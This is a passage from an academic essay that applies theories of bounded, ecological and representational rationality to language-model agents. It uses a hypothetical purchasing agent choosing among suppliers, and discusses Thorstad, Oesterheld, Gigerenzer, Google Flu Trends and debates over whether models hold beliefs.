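This fits a language model well. If a right answer is worth $1, stopping after 2,000 tokens is the best policy in the table, and it produces a wrong answer one time in ten. We can criticise a particular answer for a mistake in arithmetic without concluding that the model should have thought for longer. Thorstad's solution also explains why a person may rationally refuse to compute the digit of π, but it does not settle how to judge the bet. That requires a probability, and the usual laws of probability allow only 0 or 1. Thorstad leaves open how his view fits with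 theories based on coherence.

### Which limits excuse a mistake?

Many philosophers study how an ideal thinker would form beliefs. Ralph Wedgwood pictures "an angel perched inside the thinker's head" who knows the thinker's mental states and does all the necessary calculations. Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, replies that we are not angels. He argues that people are never required to reason in ways they cannot, just as nobody is required to lift a five-ton boulder. He adds that even reasoning they can carry out may take too much time or effort, just as it may be irrational to walk from Oxford to London when there is a train.

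Jennifer Carr objects that we excuse some mental limits, such as a small memory or slow processing, but not others, such as wishful thinking or an inflated opinion of one's own driving. She doubts that there is a principled place to draw the line, so judgements of bounded rationality will depend on where each speaker draws it.

Thorstad draws the line at cognitive architecture, by which he means the underlying structure that stays constant over time and across tasks. This structure includes working memory capacity, which people cannot change at the moment of choice, but not a habit of overestimating one's driving, because the same mind could have reasoned better. He admits that there will be disputes about particular cases but regards them as ordinary scientific disagreements.

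This line is harder to draw in a language model. The weights stay the same across orders and tasks, and the model cannot change them when it chooses a supplier, so by Thorstad's test they seem to belong to the architecture. But the weights also store whatever the model has learned, including a habit of favouring the first supplier on a list. Anyone applying the test would then have to excuse that habit, as they would a small memory.

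Bounded optimality has the same difficulty, because it depends on what counts as the machine. If the machine is a network with adjustable weights, each setting of the weights is a different program. A model that favours the first supplier is a poor program, because other weights would lead to better purchases. If the machine is the finished model, the available programs are the different instructions, temperatures and reasoning lengths that an operator could give it. The same model might then be bounded-optimal if no instruction removes the habit. Developers are interested in the first comparison, and the manufacturer, which cannot retrain the model, is interested in the second. Either can be legitimate, but a claim that a model does the best it can is hard to interpret without knowing which comparison it uses.

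### Learning what the digit is worth

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) drops the assumption of logical omniscience. In its version of Savage's problem, an agent can take 0.6 for certain or receive the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Most people would take the 0.6, because they cannot predict the digit and would expect to receive 0.5 on average. The only guidance from Bayesian decision theory is to calculate the digit, which is probably impossible in practice.

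Oesterheld and colleagues do not say what an agent should do the first time it meets such a problem. They consider an agent that faces an endless series of problems and learns from its rewards. On each occasion the agent makes a choice and estimates its reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends a choice and promises a reward. The agent is boundedly rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

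- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice. It can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall between promises and rewards in these tests grows without limit.

Suppose each problem in the series offers a choice between a certain reward of 0.6 and a new remote digit of π. One hypothesis recommends the certain reward and predicts 0.6. This prediction is always correct, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only a limited number of times, and eventually the agent's own estimate must be at least 0.6. Since the agent's estimates cannot be too high on average, it must receive at least 0.6 on average. If it cannot predict the digits, it can do this only by taking the certain reward almost every time.

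Another hypothesis recommends betting on the digits and promises 0.7. Over 100 tests, the bets will return about 50 instead of the promised 70, so the agent has a good reason to reject the hypothesis. If the certain payment were 0.4, a hypothesis that recommended betting on the digits and promised 0.49 would deliver at least that much on average, and the agent would learn to bet on them. The agent treats the digits as random without being told that they are, and without denying that their values are fixed.

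Oesterheld and colleagues show that a computer can meet these conditions by holding an auction among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose their wealth, but each receives a small allowance, so it eventually gets another chance. The agent must have more computing power than the hypotheses it considers, but only slightly more.

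The theory also covers cases in which logical omniscience leads to contradiction. In one such case, a supplier can run a copy of the purchasing agent to predict its choice. The agent can take a certain payment of 0.5, or an offer that pays 1 if the supplier predicts the agent will take the certain payment and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew its choice in advance would always have a reason to make the other one. An agent that learns in the way Oesterheld and colleagues describe finds that accepting the offer always pays nothing, and settles on the certain payment.

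Oesterheld and colleagues contrast their theory with bounded optimality, which leaves the designer to find the best program for a given machine. That is usually hard, whereas they can give a general recipe for building their agents. However, they guarantee good behaviour only in the limit. An agent that chose the worst supplier for its first million orders could still satisfy both conditions. Their agents also aim only at the reward from the current decision, so they may ignore the effect of today's order on next year's prices.

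Bounded optimality is therefore the more useful standard for a company that will place a few hundred orders and knows roughly what conditions it will face. Inductive rationality is more useful for repeated decisions in conditions that nobody can describe in advance. But it requires a record of past promises and rewards, and a model with fixed weights has no such record if it handles each order in a fresh session. The company could keep the record in ordinary software and have several copies of the model, each with different instructions, compete to place each order. A copy that repeatedly promised savings it did not deliver would then lose influence, even if nobody could explain its mistakes.

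## Gigerenzer's ecological rationality and the fit between rule and environment

Herbert Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors. One blade is what the agent can compute, and the other is the structure of the task environment, the features of a problem that determine which ways of solving it work. Explaining the behaviour requires studying both. Simon also used the example of an ant on a beach, which Viale and Gallagher retell. The ant's path is irregular and hard to describe mostly because the beach is irregular, so someone who studied only the ant could not predict where it would go.

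The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer built a theory of rationality on the fit between a strategy and its environment. Gigerenzer and Sturm (2012), in *How (far) can rationality be naturalized?*, call it ecological rationality. A strategy is rational relative to an environment if it succeeds there, as measured by its accuracy, its speed or how little information it needs. They hold that no strategy succeeds everywhere, whether it is a rule of thumb or the calculation of expected utility.

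Gigerenzer and Sturm also argue that in an uncertain environment a heuristic can be more accurate than a method that uses more information, even if gathering and processing the extra information takes no effort. People usually defend heuristics as a way to save effort by giving up some accuracy, and Gigerenzer and Sturm accept that such trades are common. Resource-rational analysis defends heuristics this way, and it implies that an agent with unlimited computation should use all the information it has. If Gigerenzer and Sturm are right, a purchasing agent with unlimited computation could still make worse purchases by considering every detail of every quote.

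### Take-the-best

The best-known heuristic in this research is take-the-best, which predicts which of two options scores higher on some criterion. It relies on cues, pieces of evidence such as whether a supplier delivers within a week. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, set out the steps:

1. If you recognise only one of the options, and recognised options tend to score higher, choose that one. If you recognise neither, guess.
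2. If you recognise both, look up the most valid cue for each of them.
3. If the cue favours one option, stop looking. If it doesn't, go on to the next most valid cue, and guess if there are none left.
4. Choose the option that the cue favours.

The validity of a cue is the proportion of correct predictions it makes when it favours one option:

$$v = \frac{R}{R+W}$$

Here $R$ is the number of right predictions and $W$ the number of wrong ones. Suppose the manufacturer wants to know which supplier will cost it least in total, including any stoppages. Its records contain 50 pairs in which only one supplier delivered within seven days, and that supplier was cheaper overall in 45 of them. The cue's validity is $45/50 = 0.90$.

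| Cue | Validity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers within seven days | 0.90 | no | yes | yes |
| Charges less than €110 a box | 0.75 | yes | yes | no |
| Has traded for ten years | 0.60 | yes | no | yes |

The agent compares A with B, finds that only B delivers within seven days, and chooses B without looking at the price. It then compares B with C. Both are fast enough, so it looks at the price and chooses B again. If it had compared A with C, it would have chosen C. The resulting ranking (B, C, A) matches the one by expected cost calculated earlier, but the agent didn't need the probabilities of delay or the cost of a stoppage. Tallying would not have helped, because each supplier has two points in its favour.

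In take-the-best, several weak cues can never outweigh a strong one. Suppose a fourth supplier, D, is fast but expensive and new. Take-the-best chooses D over A for its speed, even though A does better on both other cues. If the correct weights for the three cues are 4, 2 and 1, this choice is right, since D scores 4 and A scores 3. If they are 3, 2 and 2, it is a mistake, since D scores 3 and A scores 4. Gigerenzer and colleagues call the first set of weights non-compensatory, because each weight is larger than the sum of all those after it. They report a proof that no weighted sum of cues can be more accurate than take-the-best in an environment with this structure, if the weights fall in the same order as the validities.

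An engineer can check whether an opaque agent's choices follow this pattern by offering it pairs like A and D, in which one cue points one way and the rest point the other. Gigerenzer and Sturm describe a study that used a similar method with people. Researchers showed pairs of houses to students and convicted burglars and asked which house a burglar was more likely to break into. Take-the-best better described 72% of the burglars' decisions but only 22% of the students. A method that weighs and adds all the cues better described the rest. This suggests that experience can lead people to use fewer cues, but it doesn't show that the burglars' judgements were more accurate.

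### A contest with regression

In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested the accuracy of take-the-best on 20 sets of real data. Each set covered between 11 and 395 objects, with 3 to 19 cues per object, and the tasks included predicting house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school drop-out rates. They mainly compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that finds the cue weights that best fit past data and adds up the weighted cues. They also tested tallying and a heuristic called Minimalist, which works like take-the-best but looks up the cues in random order.

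Each method learned from one part of a data set and then made predictions about the rest. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, give the averages:

| Method | Cues used | Correct on data it had learned from | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
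| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fitted the known data best but lost nine percentage points of accuracy on new data, while take-the-best lost four. One of the tasks was to predict which of two American cities had more homeless people per head. The most valid cue was rent control, which correctly predicts a higher rate in Los Angeles than in Chicago but wrongly predicts a higher rate in New York than in Chicago. A single cue can therefore lead to mistakes even when the heuristic does well on average.

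Searching for a better order for the cues did not help either. In a test on 83 German cities with nine cues, researchers tried every possible order and kept the one that worked best on half the cities. On the other half, this order was less accurate than ordering by validity at predicting which city was larger.

The results show that using more information does not guarantee better predictions, but simple methods do not always predict best. Gigerenzer and colleagues report another comparison on the same 20 problems, in which a Bayesian network was up to three percentage points more accurate than take-the-best. The network estimated how the cues depended on one another and took days to run. A company placing large orders might reasonably pay for the extra accuracy.

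### Why less can be more

Suppose the agent has to predict how long a new supplier's next delivery will take. The supplier's true average is 7 days, with a standard deviation of 4 days. One method predicts the average of the supplier's past deliveries. The other ignores them and always predicts 6 days, the industry average.

The average squared error of either method has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f)^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f]-\mu\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[\hat f])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}$$

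Here $y$ is the actual delivery time, $\hat f$ is the prediction and $\mu$ is the true average. Bias is how far the method's average prediction is from the true average. Variance is how much its predictions would change across different samples of past deliveries. Noise is the variation in the delivery times themselves, which no method can remove. In this example it is 4², or 16.

The fixed prediction has a bias of 1 day and no variance, so its average squared error is always 1 + 0 + 16 = 17. The supplier's own average has no bias, but its variance is 16 divided by the number of deliveries it is based on.

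| Past deliveries | Error of the supplier's own average | Error of the fixed prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 + 4 + 16 = 20 | 17 |
| 16 | 0 + 1 + 16 = 17 | 17 |
| 64 | 0 + 0.25 + 16 = 16.25 | 17 |

With only four deliveries, the agent does better to ignore the supplier's record, even though it is accurate and free. Regression has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because it must estimate a weight for every cue from the same limited data. The result is overfitting, in which a method treats accidental features of its sample as lasting ones.

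The advantage of ignoring the supplier's record disappears after 16 deliveries. If deliveries were more erratic, with a standard deviation of 8 days, it would last until 64. But if the standard deviation stayed at its original value and the industry average were 3 days out instead of 1, the supplier's own average would be more accurate after two deliveries, so a heuristic that doesn't fit its environment can lose its advantage almost immediately.

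Gigerenzer and Sturm use an example from finance to show how much data an optimising method can need. The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method of dividing money among investments to get the best balance of return and risk, but he divided his own retirement savings equally. A 2009 study compared equal division with Markowitz's method and 13 other optimising methods on seven investment problems, using ten years of data to estimate each method's inputs. None of the optimising methods consistently earned more than equal division. With 50 investments, Markowitz's method would need about 500 years of data to do better, assuming that the same funds and the stock market lasted that long.

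A large sample helps only if the environment stays the same while the agent collects it. If a supplier changes its carrier after every ten deliveries, the agent will never have 16 relevant deliveries. Less-is-more effects therefore tend to disappear when samples are large and conditions are stable, and the more complex method can then use what it has learned. More cues can also favour methods that combine them. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a proof that tallying would make no mistakes if it had every possible imperfect cue, since their errors would cancel out.

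### One data point against Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends estimated how many visits to American doctors were related to flu. Google's engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries and fitted them to data from 2003 to 2007. Their model missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009, so they increased the variables to about 160. It then overestimated the proportion of flu-related visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) describes the large errors as mostly avoidable. Google closed the service in 2015.

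Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google Flu Trends with the recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's proportion of flu-related doctor visits will equal the latest one reported by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. From March 2007 to August 2015, the heuristic was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. They suggest that the heuristic could follow a sudden outbreak because it used no older data, and that Google's model may have erred because news reports prompted healthy people to search for flu.

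But a regression that used the same data point and two adjustable parameters did just as well. The main comparison also used figures that the agency had revised after publication. With the figures first published, the average error was 0.27 points for the heuristic, 0.24 for the regression and 0.42 for Google. The comparison is therefore clearer evidence for using recent official data than for having no parameters.

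The economist Jennifer Castle makes a similar objection in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2021). She argues that the heuristic won because it adapts quickly rather than because it is simple. Predicting the same number every week would be even simpler but usually useless. A complex model can adapt too, and she points out that a highly complex one had recently won a major forecasting competition.

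In the delivery example, suppose we predict that the next delivery will take as long as the last one. If the supplier's average stays at 7 days, the average squared error is 32 because each delivery is noisy, which is much worse than either of the other methods. But suppose the supplier's average suddenly rises to 17 days after 63 deliveries. After one slow delivery, predicting the next from the average of all 64 gives an expected squared error of about 113, while using only the latest still gives 32.

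Castle also says that the heuristic cannot forecast an epidemic that is growing exponentially. If cases double every week, it always predicts half the true number. In their *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues propose another heuristic, which predicts that the latest change will repeat itself. After 100 cases and then 200, it predicts 300, which is closer to the true figure of 400. On the flu data, it reduced the average error only slightly.

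They also disagree with Castle about overfitting. She argues that forecasters can control it by keeping only variables that pass a very strict statistical test. With 10,000 candidates, such a test could let through only one irrelevant variable on average. They reply that reducing 50 million search terms to 45 did not keep Google's model from failing, and that no such test can guard against a change nobody expects. Both replies are fair, but the second applies to heuristics too, since a rule that suits one kind of change can fail badly under another.

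### Stable worlds and current AI

Katsikopoulos and colleagues conclude that simple heuristics tend to do well when the future may differ from the past in unpredictable ways, and complex algorithms when conditions are more stable. They call this the unstable-world principle. They note that AI's great successes have been in well-defined games such as chess and Go, and in fairly stable tasks such as recognising faces.

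Those examples no longer cover what AI systems do. The models studied in 2025 and 2026 shop, write programs and hold conversations, and nobody can list every possible move in a conversation. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the stronger models hardly ever agreed to loss-making contracts. These results would count against the principle if it meant that complex systems can succeed only in settings like board games.

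A defender could answer that these tasks are more stable than they look. Grammar, programming languages and the conventions of bargaining change slowly, and a language model has learned them from a very large sample. This is plausible, but stability explains little if people call a task stable only after a model has succeeded at it.

The principle is also about how complex methods compare with simple ones, which none of these experiments tested directly. Liang and Xu's proposed remedy, an automatic profit check, comes closest. It is a very simple rule, and it prevents every loss-making contract that a powerful model might accept. The manufacturer doesn't yet know whether a language model can predict next month's bearing prices better than the rule "the same as this month", but it could test both on its own records. The principle gives it a good reason to run that test, but not to assume that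 the simple rule will predict better.

### Which environment, which rule and whose goals?

Almost any rule succeeds in some environment. An agent that always orders from the first supplier on a list will do very well if the list is sorted by total cost. Critics can therefore object that ecological rationality excludes nothing until someone specifies the environment. Whether one may choose the environment after seeing the behaviour is a separate dispute. Gigerenzer and Sturm respond by naming features that researchers can measure, including the degree of uncertainty, the number of options, the sample size and how much the cues overlap. They admit that nobody knows whether a complete classification is possible. They also say that these features depend partly on the agent, because uncertainty reflects what the agent knows as well as the environment itself.

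An agent also has to find the right rule for its environment. If this requires a detailed analysis, the heuristic no longer saves effort. Gigerenzer and Sturm answer that memory, feedback and the environment narrow the choice, though they concede that the process is only partly understood. In one study, people had to judge which of two Swiss cities was larger and which was farther from the town of Interlaken. Recognising a city's name is a good guide to its size, with a validity of 0.86, but almost useless for distance, at 0.51. People relied on recognition in 89% of judgements about size and 54% of those about distance, so they adjusted in the right direction but not fully.

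Feedback can teach people which rule to use. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto asked participants to act as bank consultants and judge which of two companies was more creditworthy. Over time, participants' choices became more consistent with take-the-best when that rule determined about 90% of the correct answers, and less consistent with it when a weighted sum determined them. The purchasing agent could learn this way only from a record of its earlier orders.

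Success also depends on whose goals count. One common heuristic is to do nothing if there is a default. Gigerenzer and Sturm cite figures from 2003, when 99.9% of French citizens were potential organ donors because the law assumed consent, compared with 16% in Britain, where people had to sign up. They consider the heuristic rational when whoever set the default shares the decision-maker's values. An agent that accepts a marketplace's preselected supplier may therefore serve the marketplace better than it serves the manufacturer. Ecological rationality takes goals as given, so, like Russell and Norvig's account, it does not settle which performance measure to use. That choice matters even in the investment study, where equal division came first on one financial measure and fifth on another.

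### Does incoherence do any harm?

Todd and Gigerenzer contrast coherence with correspondence, which is how well judgements match the world. They hold that the function of heuristics is to produce good decisions in the world, not to be coherent. The purchasing agent's earlier rule, to buy from the cheaper supplier unless the other is more than a week faster, is a heuristic. It led to a cycle of preferences, but a manufacturer might use it for years without meeting a broker who could exploit it.

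In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Hal Arkes, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig reviewed existing research to see whether incoherent decisions have bad consequences. Latest Thinking's *Does Logically Incoherent Decision-Making Really Have Negative Consequences?* gives the example of a patient who reacts differently to a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure. According to Gigerenzer, the findings did not support the assumption that such incoherence is harmful, and a definition of rationality should take more account of context.

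Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) studied decisions about a blood test for prostate cancer. They found no evidence that people whose beliefs violated the laws of probability suffered economic losses. But the men's beliefs about the test's benefits and harms did not explain whether they said they had taken it. If beliefs had so little influence on the decision, inconsistent beliefs could have done little harm, so the study is weak evidence about an agent that does act on its estimates.

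Incoherence can also reduce accuracy, which is one of Gigerenzer's own measures of success. The agent discussed earlier gave B a 0.7 chance of delivering by Friday and a 0.5 chance of not doing so. Lowering both numbers by 0.1 would make them coherent. It would also reduce the total squared error of the two estimates from 0.34 to 0.32 if B is on time, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if B is late. The coherent estimates are more accurate either way, even if no broker offers the agent a bet.

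The gain is small compared with what the agent could gain by learning about B. If B is on time in 95% of cases, the incoherent estimates have an average error of 0.36 and the coherent ones 0.34. Looking up B's record and using 0.95 and 0.05 would reduce the average error to 0.095. Gigerenzer is right that a manufacturer should usually worry more about whether its agent knows the facts than whether its estimates are coherent. But incoherence is a sign that at least one estimate is wrong, and an evaluator can detect it even when nobody knows the facts.

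### The environment of a language model

A language model's environment could be the text it learned from or the place where people use it. Gigerenzer and Sturm define an environment as what an agent acts in and upon. By this definition, the purchasing agent's environment is the quotes, the suppliers and the factory, because the model acts on these, whereas it only learned to predict its training text. The manufacturer also wants the agent to succeed in the factory.

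The training text matters for a different reason, since it can explain the model's habits. Suppose the text mentions large suppliers much more often than small ones, and the model favours names that appear often. This habit would help the model guess which of two suppliers is larger, just as recognition helps people judge the size of Swiss cities. It may not help the model judge which one will deliver bearings to this factory on time. The same habit, with the same weights, can therefore be ecologically rational for one question and not for another.

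Training the model on people's rankings of its answers adds another environment. A habit of agreeing with the user may earn high rankings there and then lead the purchasing agent to accept whatever delivery date a supplier proposes. Predicting such failures requires comparing the conditions in which a habit worked with those in which the model now operates. Gigerenzer and Sturm distinguish predictions about new cases from the same population from predictions about a different population, such as using a diagnostic system from Boston on patients in Michigan. Moving from public text to a particular company's suppliers is closer to the second kind, so a high score on familiar material is limited evidence that the model will succeed with those suppliers.

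An ecological explanation of a model's habit needs evidence about the training data, which outsiders often cannot inspect. Without that evidence, it is easy to invent an explanation for any habit. For example, someone could explain a shopping model's preference for the top row of a page by pointing out that web pages usually put the best results first, but the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash that Allouah and colleagues tested favoured the bottom row.

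The manufacturer can sometimes change the environment instead of the model. It can shuffle the quotes so that their order carries no information, or remove the suppliers' names so that fame doesn't matter. It could also sort the quotes by expected total cost before showing them to the agent. An agent that favours the first row would then order from B every time. It would be ecologically rational in that setting, even though it never compares prices with delivery dates.

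## Rationality as a relation among beliefs, goals and reasons

An agent that orders from B only because B is in the top row makes the right purchase, but many philosophers would deny that it acts rationally. They hold that an order is rational only if the buyer's beliefs and desires lead to it in the right way. For example, a buyer might want the lowest total cost, believe that B offers it, and order from B for that reason.

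Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish two senses of "rational". In the deflationary sense, a system is rational if it does what it is supposed to do, whatever goes on inside it. Russell and Norvig's definition is deflationary. In the representational sense, a system is rational if its behaviour arises in the proper way from internal states that represent the world, such as beliefs and desires. Simon's procedural rationality also concerns how a decision is made, but one can judge a search procedure without deciding whether the agent using it has beliefs. A purchasing agent with no beliefs or goals would be arational in the representational sense, however good its orders were.

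The difference affects what we can predict. If the agent orders from B because it believes B will cost least, it should change its order when it learns that B has doubled its prices. If it just orders from the top row, news about prices won't change what it does.

### Does a text predictor believe anything?

Hofweber and colleagues think it is too simple to argue that language models have beliefs because they know many facts, such as the capital of France, and knowing something requires believing it. A model might carry information without believing any of it, just as tracks in the snow can show a walker which animals have passed even though the snow knows nothing about wildlife.

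They grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of these states is a belief. Beliefs have a special standard of correctness, which is truth. There is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't. But if you believe it, your belief is defective, even if it makes you more confident in the kitchen. Their argument then runs as follows:

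1. A belief is defective if it is false, whatever else it achieves.
2. Whether an internal state of a model is defective depends on what that state is supposed to do.
3. If developers train a model only to predict text, its internal states are supposed to help it match the probabilities of tokens in the training data, and nothing more.
4. A false state that helps with this is not defective, so no state of such a model is a belief.

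Suppose the training text is full of advertisements that call B punctual, although B is usually late. A state that represents B as punctual helps the model predict the advertisements, so it performs its function even though it is false. The argument still holds if the model has built a detailed internal picture of the world, because a simpler, false picture may predict the text better.

Later training on people's ratings of the model's answers can change this conclusion. If the raters reward true answers, training favours internal states that contribute to truth. A false state then fails to do part of what training selected it for, so Hofweber and colleagues think it can be a belief. They suggest two other ways to make a model aim at truth: connecting it to the world through something like a camera, and training it on text that someone selected for being true, since text that merely happens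 to be true would not be enough.

One objection is that raters can only reward what they think is true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it with the old question of whether human perception connects us to the world or only to how it appears. But raters may also reward answers for being agreeable or hopeful. If the agent calls B punctual because raters liked good news, its training did not clearly connect the state behind that answer to the truth. So we need to know what the raters rewarded before concluding that a model has beliefs.

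The third step of the argument is also open to doubt. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and false beliefs can sometimes help with that. If the final objective of a selection process set the standard for every state it produced, people might have no beliefs either. One could reply that evolution selected some human states for tracking the truth because this helped people survive, but Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, make the same reply for language models. Representing physics helps a model predict the words in a physics textbook, so training on text can select for states that track the world. They are answering critics who deny that models represent anything, but their reply also weakens the contrast that Hofweber and colleagues draw between predicting text and aiming at truth.

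### Measuring how strongly a model believes something

Philosophers call the strength of a belief a credence and give it a number between 0 and 1. A language model's probabilities apply to tokens, not to claims about the world, so they are not credences. After "The capital of France is", a model may give "Paris" a fairly low probability simply because many sentences continue with "a beautiful city".

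Hofweber and colleagues propose the Minimal Assent Connection, which links a model's degree of belief to the probabilities of its replies. An evaluator asks the model "Is it the case that p?" and looks at the probability that it will agree. Suppose an engineer asks the purchasing agent whether B will deliver on time. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and other forms of agreement, such as "indeed", a total of 0.06. It gives "no" 0.50 and other forms of disagreement 0.04. The remaining 0.10 goes to replies that avoid the question, such as a request for the order number.

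Using 0.30 as the credence would ignore the other ways of agreeing. Adding them gives 0.36, but this is still too low, because the evasive replies express neither belief nor disbelief. Hofweber and colleagues therefore compare agreement only with disagreement:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Here $as(p)$ is the total probability of agreeing and $ds(p)$ is the total probability of disagreeing. The agent's credence that B will be on time is 0.36/0.90, or 0.40. Counting only "yes" and "no" gives a quick approximation, about 0.38. Hofweber and colleagues leave out replies such as "I am quite sure", which describe the model's own confidence. An evaluator can then check separately whether the model claims to be more certain than it is.

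The definition allows credences to be incoherent. If the engineer asks whether B will fail to deliver on time, the agent's answers might give a credence of 0.50. This credence and the agent's 0.40 credence that B will deliver on time add up to 0.90 instead of 1, and Hofweber and colleagues would count this against the model's rationality.

They say that the method measures only "revealed" belief, so it would not work for a model that can lie. The method also leaves out action. The agent's credence that B will be on time is 0.40, so it should expect an order from B to cost €13,800, including the expected cost of a stoppage, compared with €12,000 for C. If it still orders from B on every run, either it acts against its beliefs or its answers do not express the beliefs that guide its orders. The Minimal Assent Connection cannot distinguish these possibilities.

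### When do beliefs have to be coherent?

It isn't obvious that a language model ought to be consistent, because it learns from text that contains many contradictions, whereas people learn from a world that contains none. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model whose only task is to predict such text has no obligation to be coherent.

A model that aims at truth is different, because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. For credences, Hofweber and colleagues use a proof by the philosopher James Joyce that for any incoherent set, some coherent set is closer to the truth however things turn out. In the earlier example, lowering 0.7 and 0.5 made the two estimates of B's delivery more accurate in total either way. Philosophers also recognise norms for responding properly to evidence and reasons, and they disagree about whether coherence is a separate requirement or follows from these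 norms.

A model trained first on contradictory text and then for truthfulness is under both kinds of pressure. If the purchasing agent contradicts itself about B, it may be failing to aim at the truth, or it may have learned accurately that B's customers disagree. Hofweber and colleagues suggest training models from scratch on partly artificial text to control how much of it is contradictory. In early results, models trained on more incoherent data had more incoherent probabilities. They take this largely as a sign that rational norms are effective, but a model that merely learned its text would show the same pattern.

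They also doubt that norms for revising beliefs apply to current models, because it is unclear what would count as a model's evidence. When developers edit a model to correct a false belief, the change comes from outside rather than from the model's own response to a reason. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a model can learn from its prompt without any change to its weights. They cite work in which GPT-2, an early language model, improved as it saw more examples, much as an ideal Bayesian learner would. The purchasing agent can similarly read that B's drivers are on strike and lower its estimate that B will be on time. If it reads the message but doesn't change its estimate, we can reasonably criticise it for ignoring evidence.

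### Charity and the intentional stance

Interpretivists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. They start from that behaviour rather than looking for beliefs inside the system. The philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett are the best-known interpretivists.

Suppose we see a stranger order from C, the most expensive supplier. Perhaps they want fast delivery and believe that C is the fastest. Or they might want to save money, and either believe that C is the cheapest or know that it is the most expensive and choose badly. If we allowed for unlimited bad choices, any beliefs and desires would fit any order. Davidson therefore held that we can interpret people only by assuming that their beliefs are mostly true and consistent and that their actions mostly make sense in light of them. This assumption is called the principle of charity.

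Dennett turned a similar idea into a method of prediction, the intentional stance. One treats a system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on them. For the purchasing agent, one assumes that it has understood the quotes and wants to serve the company, and predicts that it will order from B.

On the interpretivist view, crediting a model with beliefs already assumes that it is fairly rational, so we cannot first establish that it has beliefs and then ask whether it is rational. A model can still be irrational in particular cases. If it usually chooses the cheapest adequate supplier but makes a mistake when one quote is in dollars, its other choices let us say what it wanted and where it went wrong. If no beliefs and goals made sense of its orders, we would have no grounds for calling it irrational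 either.

Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether coding agents have beliefs and desires. They find some evidence that they do in how these agents break a task into steps, write and test code, and try again when a plan fails. A natural explanation of this behavior is that the agent believes there is a bug and intends to fix it. But users set the agents' goals, each session typically starts without a memory of earlier ones, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies instead of a unified set of goals.

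They consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. A small change in wording can lead a model to behave very differently, which makes it hard to see its behaviour as serving one goal. They suggest two possible replies:

- Each session may create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. This works fairly well for a model that writes poetry in one session and plays chess in another. It works less well for the purchasing agent's different answers to an identical request, because nothing in the request gives one session different goals from the next.
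- A model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different users in order to achieve it. But then its answers are poor evidence of its beliefs, which undermines measures such as the Minimal Assent Connection.

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita (2026) objects that interpretivism attributes mental states too freely. We can explain a robot vacuum cleaner's behaviour by saying that it wants to clean the flat, but this doesn't describe what is happening inside it. DeVita also discusses David Chalmers's compromise of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which explain and predict behaviour as beliefs and desires would, without implying a human-like psychology. DeVita finds such explanations hollow. They would be enough for a manufacturer that only wants to predict its agent's orders, but they don't settle whether the agent is subject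 to the norms that apply to genuine beliefs.

### When a non-rational explanation is better

Social scientists often explain an action by showing that people had good reason to do it, given what they believed and wanted. This method fails when nobody can find a good reason. The anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard met this problem among the Azande of central Africa, who held that witchcraft passes from father to son. It seemed to follow that if one man was a witch, so were all his male relatives in that line, but the Azande did not accept this. When Evans-Pritchard pointed out the inconsistency, it did not trouble them. An interpreter can call such indifference irrational, or suspect that he has misunderstood the beliefs or what people use them for.

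Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, see a similar puzzle in language models, which are impressive in some ways and apparently irrational in others. They argue that pragmatic and pluralist approaches from the social sciences can help us understand this behaviour and recognise when it really is irrational and better explained in non-rational terms. These approaches allow more than one kind of explanation, chosen according to what we need to understand.

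Suppose the purchasing agent orders from C after writing that B would cost the company less. At least three explanations are possible, and the manufacturer can test them.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The agent cares more about delivery time than the manufacturer assumed | It will switch to B if B becomes as fast as C |
| It wants the lowest cost but failed to act on its own conclusion | It will often correct the order when someone points out the mismatch |
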